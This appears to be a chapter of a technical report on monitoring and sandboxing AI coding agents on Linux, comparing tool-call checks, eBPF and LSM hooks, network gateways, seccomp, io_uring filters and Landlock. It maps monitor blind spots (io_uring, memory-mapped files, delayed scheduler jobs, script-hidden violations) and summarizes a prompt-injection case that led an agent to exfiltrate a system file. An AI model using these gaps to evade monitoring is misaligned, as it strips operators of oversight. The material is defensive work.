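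If a program maps a 4 MB file and reads it in 1,000 pieces, a complete log of its system calls contains the calls that open and map the file, but none of the reads. This is why Cui and colleagues' prototype excludes mapped files.

The kernel still takes part occasionally. It divides memory into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, so the file fills 1,024 of them. When the program first accesses a page that isn't ready, the processor interrupts it and the kernel supplies the page. A monitor could record these interruptions, called page faults, but they are a poor measure of how much the program reads. The kernel often prepares neighboring pages at the same time, so a full pass through the file may cause far fewer than 1,024 faults, and a second pass may cause none.

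The best time for a monitor to collect information is when the program asks to map a file. The monitor can record the file, which part the program is mapping, whether the program may read, write or execute the contents, and whether the mapping is shared or private. Changes made through a shared, writable mapping go into the file without any write call, while changes in a private mapping stay in the program's memory. One LSM hook runs when the program maps a file and another runs if it later asks for different permissions, so the watch list should include both. The mapping remains after the program closes the file, until the program removes the mapping or exits.

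None of these records shows which bytes the program read. An investigator can set an upper limit by assuming it read everything it mapped, but this could be a large overestimate, for example if a database looked up one record in a 2 GB file. For a shared, writable mapping, comparing the file's contents before and after at least shows whether something changed.

Almost every program uses the mapping call to load its libraries, so forbidding the call is impractical and alerting on every mapping would be useless. A monitor can reasonably keep records of mappings of sensitive files, mappings that are both shared and writable, and executable mappings from unexpected locations, and discard most of the rest.

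The table separates memory files from interpreted code because the kernel has a different control for each.

| Interface | Assumption that fails | Record that remains | Documented control |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF | A program acts only through its own system calls | The bpf() calls that load and attach the program; the kernel's list of loaded programs | Capabilities; denial to unprivileged users, the default since Linux 5.16 |
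| Program in a memory file | Every program has a file on disk to check | Creation of the memory file; start of the program | vm.memfd_noexec, where only the value 2 rules out executable memory files |
| Code run by an interpreter | Approving program files covers all the code that runs | Start of the interpreter; executability checks, if the interpreter makes them | Executability check and its two settings, which the interpreter has to enforce |
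| Memory-mapped file | Every read makes a system call | The opening; the mapping, with its range and permissions | Permission checks at opening and mapping, but none for each access |

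## Choosing where to observe an agent

Once an operator has an inventory of interfaces, they next decide where to collect records. One action by an agent can leave traces in the agent's own software, in the kernel and on the network. The records from each place contain different information, and different platform changes make them incomplete.

| Observation point | What it records | What it assumes | Main cost | What makes it fall behind |
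|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application trace | Prompts, model calls, tool calls and results | The agent's software reports everything it does | Maintaining the recording code | New framework versions and new tools |
| Check on tool calls | Each tool call, before it runs | The call describes its own effects | Writing rules; a short delay before each call | New tools, or new ways to run old ones |
| System calls | Chosen calls, with arguments and results | Each operation makes its own call | Processing time for each call | New calls, and interfaces such as io_uring |
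| LSM hooks | Permission checks on files, programs and connections | The kernel checks each operation | Processing time for each check; kernel expertise | New kinds of operation, and changes to the hooks |
| Network or host outside | Connections, amounts of data, disk changes | The activity reaches the outside | Extra infrastructure; decryption if contents matter | New protocols, and work that stays on the agent's machine |

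### Application traces

Errico rates recording from inside the agent's code highest for context, because that code has direct access to the user's request, the conversation and the agent's memory. Recording this way takes little processing time, but someone has to maintain it. Errico lists three gaps: calls that bypass the recording code, native code, and tools added after the original integration. An added tool can make a trace incomplete even if the operating system never changes, since a developer can add one in an afternoon and forget to record its use.

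Langfuse can connect work done by several programs if each one passes on a shared identifier, but in the comparison described earlier, the file that linked the programs carried none. Cui and colleagues therefore attribute the missing records to where the recording code was installed, not to a defect in Langfuse. An operator could add recording code to more programs, but not to every program that an agent might download or write during a task.

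OpenAI's coding agent Codex gives extension scripts access to the conversation transcript, but *Hooks*, the documentation for this feature, warns that the transcript's format may change. A monitor that reads the transcript therefore needs testing after each update to the agent.

Errico treats the agent's framework as untrusted because it handles web pages and documents that may contain malicious instructions. A trace written by that framework can help explain an action, but an investigator who suspects the framework needs a record made outside it.

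### Checks on tool calls

A check on tool calls can block a call because it runs before the framework carries the call out. One public example is Prempti, which applies the rule engine of Falco, an open-source security monitor, to coding agents. The Falco team introduced it on 12 May as an experimental project, according to *Introducing Prempti* (2026) from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Falco.

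Grasso's *Introducing Prempti*, on Falco's own site, describes how Falco checks a coding agent's tool calls. A hook in the agent fires before each call, and an interceptor sends the details to Falco through a local socket. Falco compares them with its rules, and the interceptor returns a verdict to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. A denial includes an explanation that the agent can pass on to the user.

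Prempti enforces its verdicts by default. In monitor mode, it logs them but lets every call through. Grasso recommends running a few sessions in this mode to adjust the rules before blocking anything. The default rules cover matters such as file access outside the project directory, stored credentials and attempts to disable the agent's sandbox. Prempti runs on Linux, macOS and Windows without administrator rights, so it suits developers' laptops where installing a kernel monitor would be difficult.

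However, Prempti evaluates the call as the agent declares it. Grasso explains that if an agent compiles and runs a program, Falco receives the two commands but no information about what the program does. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* describes coverage as strongest for structured tools, such as those that read, write and edit files. A call to one of these tools includes the file's name, but a shell command may start a script that opens hundreds of files the command doesn't list. Both Falco pages recommend kernel monitoring on Linux to observe what such programs and scripts do.

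Tool-call checks can also fall behind the agent's own software. In May 2026, OpenAI's documentation called the equivalent check in Codex "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex could often do the same work through another tool. It also said that interception of a newer mechanism for running shell commands was incomplete, which is the same problem that openat2 poses for system-call monitors.

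### How much do tool-call checks miss?

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared tool-call checks with rules enforced in the kernel. The study took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects, such as running the tests before committing code. For each rule, a language model wrote two sequences of actions that followed it and three that broke it. One violation used a tool call directly, another used a script, and the third hid the forbidden action behind a harmless-looking command. This produced 190 sequences, of which 114 were violations.

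The three systems that examined tool calls detected 34 to 40 percent of the violations. ActPlane, which checks events in the kernel through eBPF, detected 77.2 percent. All the systems performed similarly on direct violations, but the three that examined tool calls detected almost none of the hidden ones.

The size of this gap depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. A check that caught every direct violation but no indirect ones would score 33 percent, because direct violations made up a third of the total. The gap would probably be smaller for an agent that seldom writes scripts. Indirect violations matter more for a coding agent, which writes and runs programs as part of its ordinary work.

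ActPlane still missed nearly a quarter of the violations. It also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, and the researchers attribute 17 of those errors to overly broad rules. A check in the kernel can examine more events, but someone still has to write rules that match the right ones.

### System calls and the design of AgentSight

A monitor that observes system calls can follow an agent's child processes whatever language they are written in, and without relying on them to report what they do. AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in August 2025, combines this kind of monitoring with a record of the messages between the agent and its model.

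AgentSight uses eBPF probes on encryption libraries such as OpenSSL to copy prompts and responses in readable form. Other eBPF probes record program starts and selected system calls. The paper names openat2 (which opens files), connect (which opens network connections), and execve (which starts programs). A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that do not descend from the agent.

A separate program then matches model responses with system events. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event. Finally, a second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the behavior fits the task.

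The researchers tested this on a prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to redirect it. They asked an agent to download and build a C project, and a hidden instruction on a linked web page led it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the session a high attack score because the actions did not fit the stated goal. This is a good example of what the combined record can show, but a single constructed case does not establish how often the same method would flag an ordinary build.

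### What kernel monitoring costs

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead on three tasks, running each three times with the monitor and three times without. Bao and colleagues later measured AgentSight on similar tasks, with five runs each and newer versions of the agent and kernel.

| Task | Without AgentSight (2025) | With AgentSight (2025) | Reported overhead (2025) | Overhead in the later test (2026) |
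|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The AgentSight paper's headline overhead of less than 3 percent is the average of its three results, not an upper limit. The task with the highest overhead in the first test did not have the highest in the second. These tasks include time spent waiting for a remote model, and Bao and colleagues note that the number of exchanges with the model varies between runs. In their own test, compiling finished 0.1 percent faster with one configuration of their tool than with no monitoring. An operator can expect an overhead of a few percent on tasks like these, but a difference of one or two percentage points is too small to be a basis for choosing between monitors.

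In the ActPlane measurements, total overhead stayed low even though individual operations slowed down considerably. Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds normally, 1.24 with one active rule, and 13.40 with 100 rules, about 23 times as long as normal. But 32 rules slowed a replay of an agent's tool actions by only 1.9 percent, because file operations took up so little of the session. On a build of the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files, the overhead was 6.5 percent with 32 rules and up to 8.4 percent with 100.

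Performance overhead is therefore a fairly weak reason to leave interfaces unmonitored, provided the monitor filters events inside the kernel. It is a stronger reason when the monitor stops the program at each system call, as the slowdown Chowdhury measured for strace shows.

### Is the kernel boundary stable and complete?

Zheng and colleagues argue for observing an agent from outside its code. They say that system calls change far more slowly than agent frameworks, and that monitoring at the kernel captures every system action.

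The claim about stability holds for existing calls. Linux developers take care to keep old programs working, so programs will probably keep using execve for years, and monitors can keep watching it. But the kernel also gains new interfaces, as io_uring's growth shows, and the stability of old calls doesn't help a monitor observe new ones.

The claim that nothing goes unobserved is false for the calls the paper names. The researchers tested AgentSight on Linux 6.14, where a program could open a file with openat2, the older openat or io_uring. The paper presents its list of calls as examples, so AgentSight may well watch openat too, but a program that opens a file through io_uring makes neither call. A program can also use io_uring to open a network connection without calling connect, but it cannot use io_uring to start another program, so it cannot avoid execve this way.

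The ActPlane paper, which has the same lead author, makes the narrower claim that the engine checks every event that reaches a configured hook. An operator can test that claim, but it doesn't establish full coverage, because some relevant operations may not reach any of those hooks.

AgentSight's filter can also exclude activity that the agent caused. An agent might schedule a job for the system's scheduler to run an hour later. As Bao and colleagues point out, the resulting process descends from the scheduler, so it falls outside the agent's process tree and far outside the time window. The process makes ordinary system calls that AgentSight could record, but the filter discards them.

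The probes on encryption libraries have a similar weakness. If an update moves the agent to a library without a probe, the monitor will stop recording prompts but continue to record system events. An alert for sessions that contain system events but no model calls would catch this.

A monitor that observes system calls can also record inaccurate arguments. When a program asks to open a file, the path is initially in the program's own memory. Isovalent's *File Monitoring with eBPF and Tetragon (Part 1)* explains that the path can change after the monitor reads it and before the kernel copies it, so the record may name the wrong file. A hook placed after the copy avoids this because the program can no longer alter what the hook reads.

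### How one LSM hook covers several routes

Programs can read a file in many ways, including calling read, using an optimized call like sendfile that moves data without passing it through the program, or submitting a request through io_uring. A monitor of system calls has to handle each route separately. According to *Filename access*, from the documentation of the eBPF-based monitor Tetragon, these routes all reach the function security_file_permission. Tetragon hooks that function instead of monitoring every system call.

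The routes meet there because the kernel has to decide whether to allow each read. The process works as follows:

1. A request reaches the kernel, and the kernel finds the open file that it refers to.
2. Before moving any data, the kernel calls security_file_permission with the file and the kind of access requested.
3. That function runs the code that security modules have registered for the hook, in an order set by the kernel's configuration.
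4. The code returns zero to permit the operation or an error to refuse it.

A monitor can register an eBPF program at this hook. Suppose a process reads a file 1,000 times, with 400 ordinary read calls and 600 io_uring requests in polling mode. A system-call log will contain only the 400 ordinary reads, but the LSM hook will run for all 1,000.

If a future kernel adds another way to read files, its developers have a strong reason to include the same check. Without it, programs could use the new route to get around SELinux and other access controls, and other developers would treat that as a security flaw. A monitor built on LSM hooks therefore benefits from work that kernel developers have to do anyway. Those developers can still make mistakes, so a new route needs a test before anyone assumes that it reaches the hook.

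*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that a program at an LSM hook can also deny an operation, while one at a tracepoint or an ordinary kernel probe can only observe it and raise an alert. ActPlane blocks operations at LSM hooks and uses tracepoints for rules that kill a process after a violation. Killing a process can prevent its next action, but it cannot undo a file deletion that has already happened.

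Which hook a monitor uses determines how much data it records. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Development* explains that the inode_permission hook runs when a program opens a file, among other times, while file_permission runs when the program reads or writes. A monitor that only needs to know which files an agent opened can use a hook that runs when a file is opened, and so avoid recording thousands of reads.

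An operator also has to confirm that the hooks are available. Smalley and colleagues note that the LSM framework is an optional part of the kernel. A running system lists its active modules in /sys/kernel/security/lsm, and a monitor that relies on eBPF at these hooks should check at startup that the list includes bpf.

### Where LSM hooks fall short

Access to memory-mapped files is the clearest case of an operation with no suitable hook. According to the kernel documentation, the file_permission hook does not cover access through mapped memory, so a monitor has to rely on the hooks for the mapping itself.

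An LSM hook also runs too early to record the result. A permitted read may still fail, or return fewer bytes than the program requested. A monitor that has to both block operations and accurately record completed transfers needs hooks before and after each one.

New kinds of operation can still require a monitor to watch new hooks. Linux 5.2 introduced the move_mount system call, which moves a mounted file system to another place in the directory tree and has its own hook. A monitor attached only to the older hook for mounting would have missed moves made through the new call. New kinds of operation are added less often than new routes to existing ones, but someone has to check for new hooks at each kernel upgrade.

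Hooks can also change or disappear, because they are internal to the kernel and ordinary programs do not depend on them as an interface. The documentation by Smalley and colleagues opens by noting that the programming interfaces it describes are outdated. A change in when the kernel calls a hook is harder to notice than the hook's removal.

### Following work through files with Agent-Warden

The scheduler example shows why recording individual operations may not be enough. An investigator may have a complete record of a program reading a file but no indication that an agent wrote that file the day before. Agent-Warden, published in September 2026, connects such events by marking processes and files that the agent has influenced.

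Each process and file has a mark m, which is either 0 or 1. The agent starts at 1. When an event carries influence from a to b, the monitor updates the mark on b:

m(b) ← m(b) OR m(a)

Cui and colleagues define four rules for when this happens.

| Event | Mark passes from | Mark passes to |
|---|---|---|
| A process starts another | Parent | Child |
| A process writes to a file | Process | File |
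| A process reads a file | File | Process |
| A process exits | Child | Parent |

A process keeps its mark when it switches to another program, and a file keeps its mark when it is renamed. In the test with Langfuse, Agent-Warden therefore marked the program that read the agent's renamed file, although that program did not descend from the agent. One such read came tens of seconds after the agent's main work ended.

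The rule for exits is deliberately broad. An agent may start a short-lived process to do some work, and the rule keeps that work connected to the parent even if the parent never used the result. A mark is therefore evidence only of possible influence. Marks may also spread widely on a busy machine, for example if a marked process writes to a configuration file that many programs read.

The researchers inspected the graph from each of the 30 runs per configuration by hand and found that the tool had applied all four rules and handled the rename correctly every time.

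One test measured the overhead of two ways of storing the marks, over 1,000 rapid cycles of creating processes and reading, writing and renaming files. One version used a table indexed by process number, and the other attached marks to the kernel's own records of processes and files. On an AMD machine, overhead averaged 0.2 percent with the table and 1.1 percent with the kernel records, with standard deviations larger than the averages. On a slower ARM machine, both averaged 3.5 percent.

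The prototype cannot observe io_uring or memory-mapped files, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. If the agent's script writes a file through io_uring, the file is never marked, and neither is a program that later reads it. One missed write can therefore leave all the activity that follows from it out of the agent's history. The marks on files also disappear after a reboot, or if the kernel discards its in-memory record of a file to free space.

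AgentLoupe, the labeling tool by Bao and colleagues, also lets an investigator trace a delayed action to a particular prompt. It added 4.5 to 8.0 percent overhead, and the researchers have not yet measured how often it links unrelated events or misses real links.

### Observing from the network or the host

A network monitor outside the agent's machine can record a message's destination, time and size however the program asked the kernel to send it. A message sent through io_uring, for example, produces the same kind of network traffic as one sent by an ordinary system call. A monitor on a separate machine is also harder for the agent to interfere with.

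Monitoring an agent's traffic only works if the traffic has to pass through the monitor. Errico describes a gateway between an agent and its tools, and recommends configuring the network so that all tool traffic goes through it. If the gateway fails, tool calls fail too, so the failure is noticeable. The gateway can check structured calls against rules, but it has no record of shell commands, local file access or connections that use another protocol.

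Changes in how agents work have already made gateways between an agent and its model less useful. Agentic Software Engineering, a guide for practitioners, used to recommend analyzing traffic at these gateways. It now recommends hooks in the agent, because coding agents read and edit files within their own environment, where a gateway cannot monitor them. Encryption also limits gateways, since one that does not decrypt traffic can record that an agent sent 40 MB to a server but not what the data contained.

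The kind of isolation determines what a host can record. Containers share the host's kernel, so a monitor on the host can use the same system-call and LSM hooks for processes inside a container while staying out of the agent's reach. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Its host can record network traffic and changes to the virtual disk, but matching disk blocks to file names takes extra work, and reads from the guest's memory cache never reach the disk.

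### Why kernel monitoring is insufficient alone

Errico's AARM specification, published in February 2026, compares four places to enforce rules. It rates resistance to bypass as very high for kernel monitoring, high for a gateway and medium for code inside the agent. The rating for hooks provided by an agent's vendor depends on the vendor. These ratings are Errico's judgments, not test results, and the kernel rating assumes the monitor's hooks cover the interfaces in use.

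Despite its top rating, a kernel monitor cannot meet the specification alone. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize sales figures and email the summary to a manager. The agent reads a customer database and then sends a message to an outside address. A kernel monitor can record the file access and the connection, and can block the connection if the address is on a forbidden list. But because of the semantic gap, it cannot determine whether this message is the one the user wanted. AARM requires a system to make such decisions, and to suspend an action when it lacks the information to decide.

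For organizations that host their own agents, Errico recommends enforcing rules in the agent's code or at a gateway, with kernel monitoring as a backstop. Organizations that use an agent hosted by a vendor usually can't install any of these, so they depend on the vendor's hooks and on records from the services the agent uses.

### An example: a coding agent in a container

Suppose an operator runs a coding agent in a container on its own Linux server. The container has no privileges to load eBPF programs. The operator has changed the default seccomp profile to permit io_uring because a test database needs it. A user asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the session goes as follows:

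1. The agent reads the source code with its file tool.
2. It writes a test script and runs it from the shell.
3. The script starts the database, which makes 500 writes through io_uring.
4. A test program maps a 20 MB data file and reads part of it.
5. The script sends a report to a company server over an encrypted connection.

| Observation point | Recorded in this session | Left unseen |
|---|---|---|
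| Application trace | The request, the model's replies, the tool calls and the script's printed output | Files and connections used by the script, unless it prints them |
| Check on tool calls | The source file's path and the command that runs the script, in time to block either | Everything the script does after it starts |
| System calls for files, programs and connections | Program starts, ordinary file access, the mapping of the data file and the connection | The 500 database writes, reads from mapped memory and the user's request |
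| LSM hooks for the same activities | Permission checks for all of these, including the 500 writes | Which parts of the data file the program read, whether permitted operations succeeded, and the user's request |
| Network gateway | The report's destination, time and size | All local work, and the report's contents |

No single observation point is adequate here. The operator could start with LSM hooks on the host, since they cover the database writes and keep working whichever program the script starts. The hooks should cover opening, reading, writing and mapping files, starting programs and making connections. An application trace would supply the request and the tool calls. If the operator can maintain only two sources of records, these two are the best pair, because each contains most of what the other lacks.

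A tool-call check would be a useful third layer because it can refuse an obviously forbidden command before any process starts and tell the agent why. Such explanations helped in the ActPlane study, where agents corrected their behavior after 97.7 percent of detected violations when given specific feedback and after 31.4 percent when given a generic refusal. A network gateway that permits only approved destinations would add a record that the container cannot alter.

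The operator then needs a way to join the records. Container and process identifiers connect most kernel events to the session, and timestamps connect them approximately to tool calls. For the database writes, the monitor also has to identify the program that owns the io_uring instance.

Even with all four layers, the operator would not know which parts of the 20 MB file the test program read or what the encrypted report contained. If the file held customer records, the operator could not use the logs to rule out that some of them were in the report. The operator could inspect reports when they arrive at the company server. It would be simpler to replace the customer records with invented test data before giving the agent access to the file.

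## Closing interfaces the monitor cannot see into

Some operations go unrecorded wherever an operator places the hooks. The operator can still shrink the set of blind spots by taking an interface away from the agent. In the notation used earlier, B = P \ W gets smaller when W gains an interface or when P loses one.

For each interface in the inventory, the operator has to check whether the monitor records operations on it well enough and, if not, whether the agent's work depends on them. The operator should remove any poorly monitored interface that the work doesn't need. If the work does need it, the operator can restrict it to a few operations or move the program that uses it away from the agent.

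Some entries have to stay, because nearly every program maps its libraries into memory and a coding agent would be of little use without an interpreter. But most agents can do their work without using io_uring, loading eBPF programs or creating executable memory files.

### How seccomp refuses a call

Seccomp is the usual tool for blocking system calls on Linux. A process installs a filter written in classic BPF, the simpler predecessor of eBPF, and the kernel runs it at the start of each system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number, its arguments and some metadata, including the processor architecture. It returns an action, such as permitting the call, logging and permitting it, returning an error or killing the process. If several filters return different actions, the kernel applies the most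 severe. Child processes inherit the filters.

An operator can use the logging action to find out which calls an agent needs. The operator can run typical tasks with a filter that logs every call outside a proposed permit list, and later refuse the calls that never appeared in the logs. A week of logs may still miss a tool that the agent uses once a month.

A filter written by hand also has to check the architecture. Some processors support more than one way of making system calls, and the same number can refer to a different call in each. A filter that checks only the number may permit a call its author meant to block.

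Many system call arguments are memory addresses, and a seccomp filter cannot read the data stored there. When a program opens a file with openat, for example, the filter can read the address of the path but not the path itself. This restriction is deliberate, because the program could change the path after the filter had checked it. Seccomp can therefore block all openat calls, or only those that request write access, but it cannot block access to a particular file. The documentation says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and suggests combining it with other controls, such as a Linux security module.

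### Why io_uring was all or nothing

A seccomp filter cannot inspect io_uring operations, because programs put their requests in shared memory. LWN's *Task-level io_uring restrictions* calls io_uring "for all practical purposes, an independent system-call API". The filter can either refuse the call that creates a ring or permit it, along with every operation the running kernel supports. Axboe (2026) acknowledged in *io_uring cBPF filter support* that container software and systemd therefore had to refuse io_uring entirely if filtering was critical.

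The permit list for individual rings, available since 2020, didn't solve this because a script can create its own ring and skip the list. To use the list, a program has to create a ring in a disabled state, register the list and then enable the ring. This allows a program to limit a ring before handing it to something less trusted.

Permitting io_uring can also weaken the other rules in a filter. For example, Docker blocks containers from creating AF_ALG sockets, which give access to the kernel's cryptographic functions, because of a vulnerability published in 2026. But a seccomp rule on the socket call doesn't apply to sockets created through io_uring. An operator who makes an exception for io_uring therefore has to reconsider every rule in the profile that restricts operations io_uring can also perform. Docker dealt with a similar problem in socketcall, an older system call that carries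 many network operations on some processors, by blocking it entirely.

### Docker's default profile

Docker's default profile allows only the system calls on a list, which leaves out around 44 of more than 300, including the three for io_uring. Docker says it blocks these three because programs can exploit vulnerabilities in io_uring to break out of containers.

The profile used to permit io_uring. In July 2020, a commenter on LWN's *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (2020) noted this and said the decision might need revisiting as io_uring gained features. New operations did not force a review, because they used system calls that were already on the permit list.

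The process works reasonably well for new system calls. Lukic and van Stijn (2022) reviewed system calls added in Linux 5.12 to 5.16. They permitted three for all containers and two only for containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The update reached Docker's 20.10 series in August 2022, sixteen months after Linux 5.12 was released. Until then, some containers couldn't use the new calls.

Maintainers can also guard against reopening a closed interface by accident. A Google-hosted copy of the source code for containerd, a program that runs containers, includes an automated test that fails if someone adds any io_uring call back to the default list of permitted calls.

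However, an operator shouldn't assume that a monitor can observe every interface Docker's profile permits, because Docker's maintainers decide whether a call is safe for containers in general. For example, they permit the call that maps files into memory, although reads from a mapped file leave no record.

### Google's restrictions

Google pays researchers who demonstrate exploits of the Linux kernel. By June 2023 it had paid $1.8 million, around $1 million of it for exploits of io_uring, according to Google (2023). In the preceding year, 60 percent of submissions exploited io_uring, as did every submission that got past Google's experimental protections.

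Koczka (2023), in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*, listed what Google was doing about it.

| System | Position in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| ChromeOS | Disabled, while developers looked for ways to sandbox it |
| Android | Out of reach of apps through seccomp; later releases to limit it to a few system processes through SELinux |
| GKE Autopilot, a managed service for running containers | Google was investigating whether to disable it by default |
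| Google's production servers | Disabled |

Google credited io_uring's developers with fixing flaws promptly, but considered the interface safe only for trusted components. The payment figures are good evidence that io_uring was a productive target at the time, but weaker evidence of how many flaws it had compared with the rest of the kernel, since researchers may have concentrated on it after the first rewards. The maximum reward had also risen from $50,000 in 2021 to $133,000 in August 2022, which probably attracted more researchers.

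Google refused io_uring because of the risk of exploitation, not because of missing records. A ChromeOS developer explained this in August 2023, in a discussion of whether to add an LSM hook for creating rings. In *Add LSM access controls for io_uring_setup*, Smalley (2023) replied that the security module developers would be open to a new hook if someone found a path through io_uring that reached a shared resource or did something privileged without an existing check. An operator whose monitor uses LSM hooks may therefore gain little visibility by refusing io_uring, but the risk of exploitation is still a reason to refuse it.

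In 2023 Rizzo proposed a setting that disables the creation of new rings across a host, for cases where seccomp is impractical. Linux has included it since version 6.6. An administrator can change it without a reboot, and one of its levels applies only to unprivileged processes. It is less selective than a container profile because it also affects the operator's own databases.

### The Lix build sandbox

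Lix is a package manager that builds software in a sandbox. Its developers blocked io_uring for a reason much closer to a monitor maintainer's concerns. In the notes for version 2.91, Lix (2024) explains that a sandbox could not choose which io_uring operations to allow, and that new operations "are routinely added". In *Block io_uring in the Linux sandbox*, alois31 (2024) wrote that io_uring had no dangerous operations at the time, but nobody could guarantee this would last. Blocking it was meant to keep the sandbox sound on future kernels, and had caused no problems in practice.

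A program that tries to use io_uring in the Lix sandbox gets the same error as on a kernel built without it. Docker's profile returns a permission error instead. Lix's choice probably breaks less legitimate software, because a program written to run on older kernels should already be able to continue without io_uring.

Lix merged this change along with two others. One turned the sandbox's system call filter into an allowlist. The other made the build stop if the filter failed to install, because otherwise a build could have run with no filter and the people relying on it might not have noticed.

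### The filters in Linux 7.0

In January 2026, Axboe proposed restrictions that apply to a whole process. The original version could only permit or forbid each operation. Within a month it had become a set of filters that can also examine some of an operation's details, and Torvalds merged them on 10 February, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.c*.

The kernel handles a filtered request as follows:

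1. It takes the request from the submission queue.
2. It prepares the operation, which includes copying any further data that the filter will need from the program's memory into its own.
3. It runs each filter registered for that operation, giving it the copied data.
4. If every filter permits the operation, the kernel carries it out. If any filter refuses, the program gets a permission error.

The copying in step 2 avoids the problem that keeps seccomp from following addresses. For sockets, a filter can examine the family, type and protocol, so an operator can refuse AF_ALG sockets here too. For file openings, it can examine the access flags, the mode and the rules for following the path. This makes io_uring filters more precise than seccomp for the openat2 call, which keeps its flags in a structure in the program's memory that seccomp can't read.

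The filters still can't examine the path of a file or the destination of a connection, according to liburing's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*. An operator can use them to stop a program from opening any file for writing through io_uring, but needs another control to protect just one directory.

Each filter covers one operation. By default, the kernel permits operations that have no filter, so a policy that filters only the dangerous ones won't cover operations added to io_uring later. The IO_URING_BPF_FILTER_DENY_REST option makes the kernel refuse every operation without a filter. This turns the policy into a permit list, which Lix's developers lacked in 2024.

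Brauner (2026), reviewing the patch, disliked having to write a program for every operation and asked for filters that could apply to all of them. With the option to refuse every other operation, only the operations the agent needs require filters. An agent that needs five operations requires five short filters, even if the kernel supports 65.

A process can add filters but can't remove them, and each added filter can only narrow what is permitted. Child processes inherit the filters and can't loosen them either. An agent's script therefore can't start another program to regain an operation that the launcher blocked.

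If a later kernel version lets filters examine an additional field, an older filter will still load but will ignore that field. A strict option makes loading fail instead, so the operator knows to review the filter. io_uring is also still gaining other kinds of abilities. In March 2026, Axboe accepted changes that let it run BPF programs, according to LWN (2026). A review limited to the list of operations could therefore miss important changes.

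The filters only permit or deny operations. They don't record the ones they permit, so the monitor still needs hooks for those.

### Installing restrictions before the agent starts

According to the liburing manual, the launching process first sets no_new_privs, a flag that prevents it and its children from gaining privileges by running certain programs. It then registers the filters on itself before creating rings or starting other processes. A launcher with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can skip the flag, but there is little reason to do so before starting an agent.

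The order matters because a filter doesn't affect rings that already exist. If the launcher opened a ring earlier and the agent inherited it, the agent could keep using it without restriction. Seccomp and Landlock also need no_new_privs or a privileged launcher, so an operator can combine all three:

1. Close any files and rings that the agent shouldn't inherit.
2. Set no_new_privs.
3. Apply the Landlock policy.
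4. Register the io_uring filters, and set the option to refuse the rest on the last one.
5. Install the seccomp filter.
6. Start the agent.

The option belongs on the last io_uring filter because it blocks every operation that has no filter yet, and later filters can't unblock them. Seccomp also comes late, because a strict seccomp filter might block the system calls needed to set up the other restrictions.

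Docker applies the container's seccomp profile before the launcher starts, so the profile must permit the io_uring calls that the launcher needs to register its filters. The launcher is then responsible for the restrictions from that point on. If any step fails, it should stop instead of starting the agent with fewer restrictions. A shell that someone later opens in the same container won't have the launcher's filters, because it doesn't descend from the launcher.

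### Landlock and its versions

Landlock provides some of the file path restrictions that seccomp cannot. Brindus, in *seccomp*, gave that as the reason for adding Landlock's system calls to Docker's permit list. A process needs no privileges to use Landlock, and any child processes it creates afterward inherit the restrictions.

A Landlock policy lists the kinds of access it handles, such as reading files, writing files or making TCP connections. The kernel refuses all access of those kinds except where a rule in the policy permits it. For example, a policy could handle reading and writing files, permit reading under /usr and permit both in the project directory. Writing anywhere else would fail.

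Landlock has gained new rights over time. The Linux man page *landlock(7)* lists its first eight versions with their kernel releases, and the Linux kernel documentation also covered versions 9 and 10 by June 2026.

| Landlock version | Linux release | What a policy gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Control over reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Permission to move or link files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
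| 3 | 6.2 | Control over cutting files short |
| 4 | 6.7 | Control over TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control over device-specific commands |
| 6 | 6.12 | Control over signals and some local sockets that reach processes outside the sandbox |
| 7 | 6.15 | Settings for logging refused access |
| 8 | 7.0 | The option to restrict all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | – | Control over local sockets that have a file path |
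| 10 | – | Control over UDP ports |

Suppose an operator wrote a policy for version 3 of Landlock and has since moved to a kernel that supports version 10. The policy still restricts the same file operations, and the agent can still use TCP and UDP freely. Landlock's developers chose this behavior so that a kernel update wouldn't break applications. Landlock blocks anything a policy doesn't explicitly allow within the kinds of access the policy names, but it leaves all other kinds open. To restrict the newer kinds, the operator has to add them to the policy by hand.

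A policy can also be newer than the kernel it runs on. For example, a kernel with Landlock version 8 can't enforce a policy's UDP right. The documentation advises application developers to drop unsupported rights and enforce the rest, since they can't choose their users' kernels. An operator who controls the machines can instead have the launcher refuse to start the agent below a required version. The launcher should check Landlock's version number rather than the kernel's, because distributions sometimes add newer features to older kernels.

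Unlike seccomp, Landlock checks access at LSM hooks, so a policy that forbids opening a file should also apply to requests made through io_uring.

Landlock still doesn't control several kinds of access, including changes to a file's permissions or owner. It also doesn't restrict files that the process opened before the policy took effect. Its network rules apply to port numbers, not addresses, so a policy that permits connections to port 443 permits them to any server on that port. Landlock allows at most 16 layers of policy, which could matter if an agent starts tools that sandbox themselves and start further tools.

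### What a virtual machine changes

An operator can also run the agent in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. An attacker who compromised the guest through a flaw in its kernel's io_uring code would then need another flaw to reach the host. This largely addresses the concern behind Docker's and Google's decisions, at least for the host.

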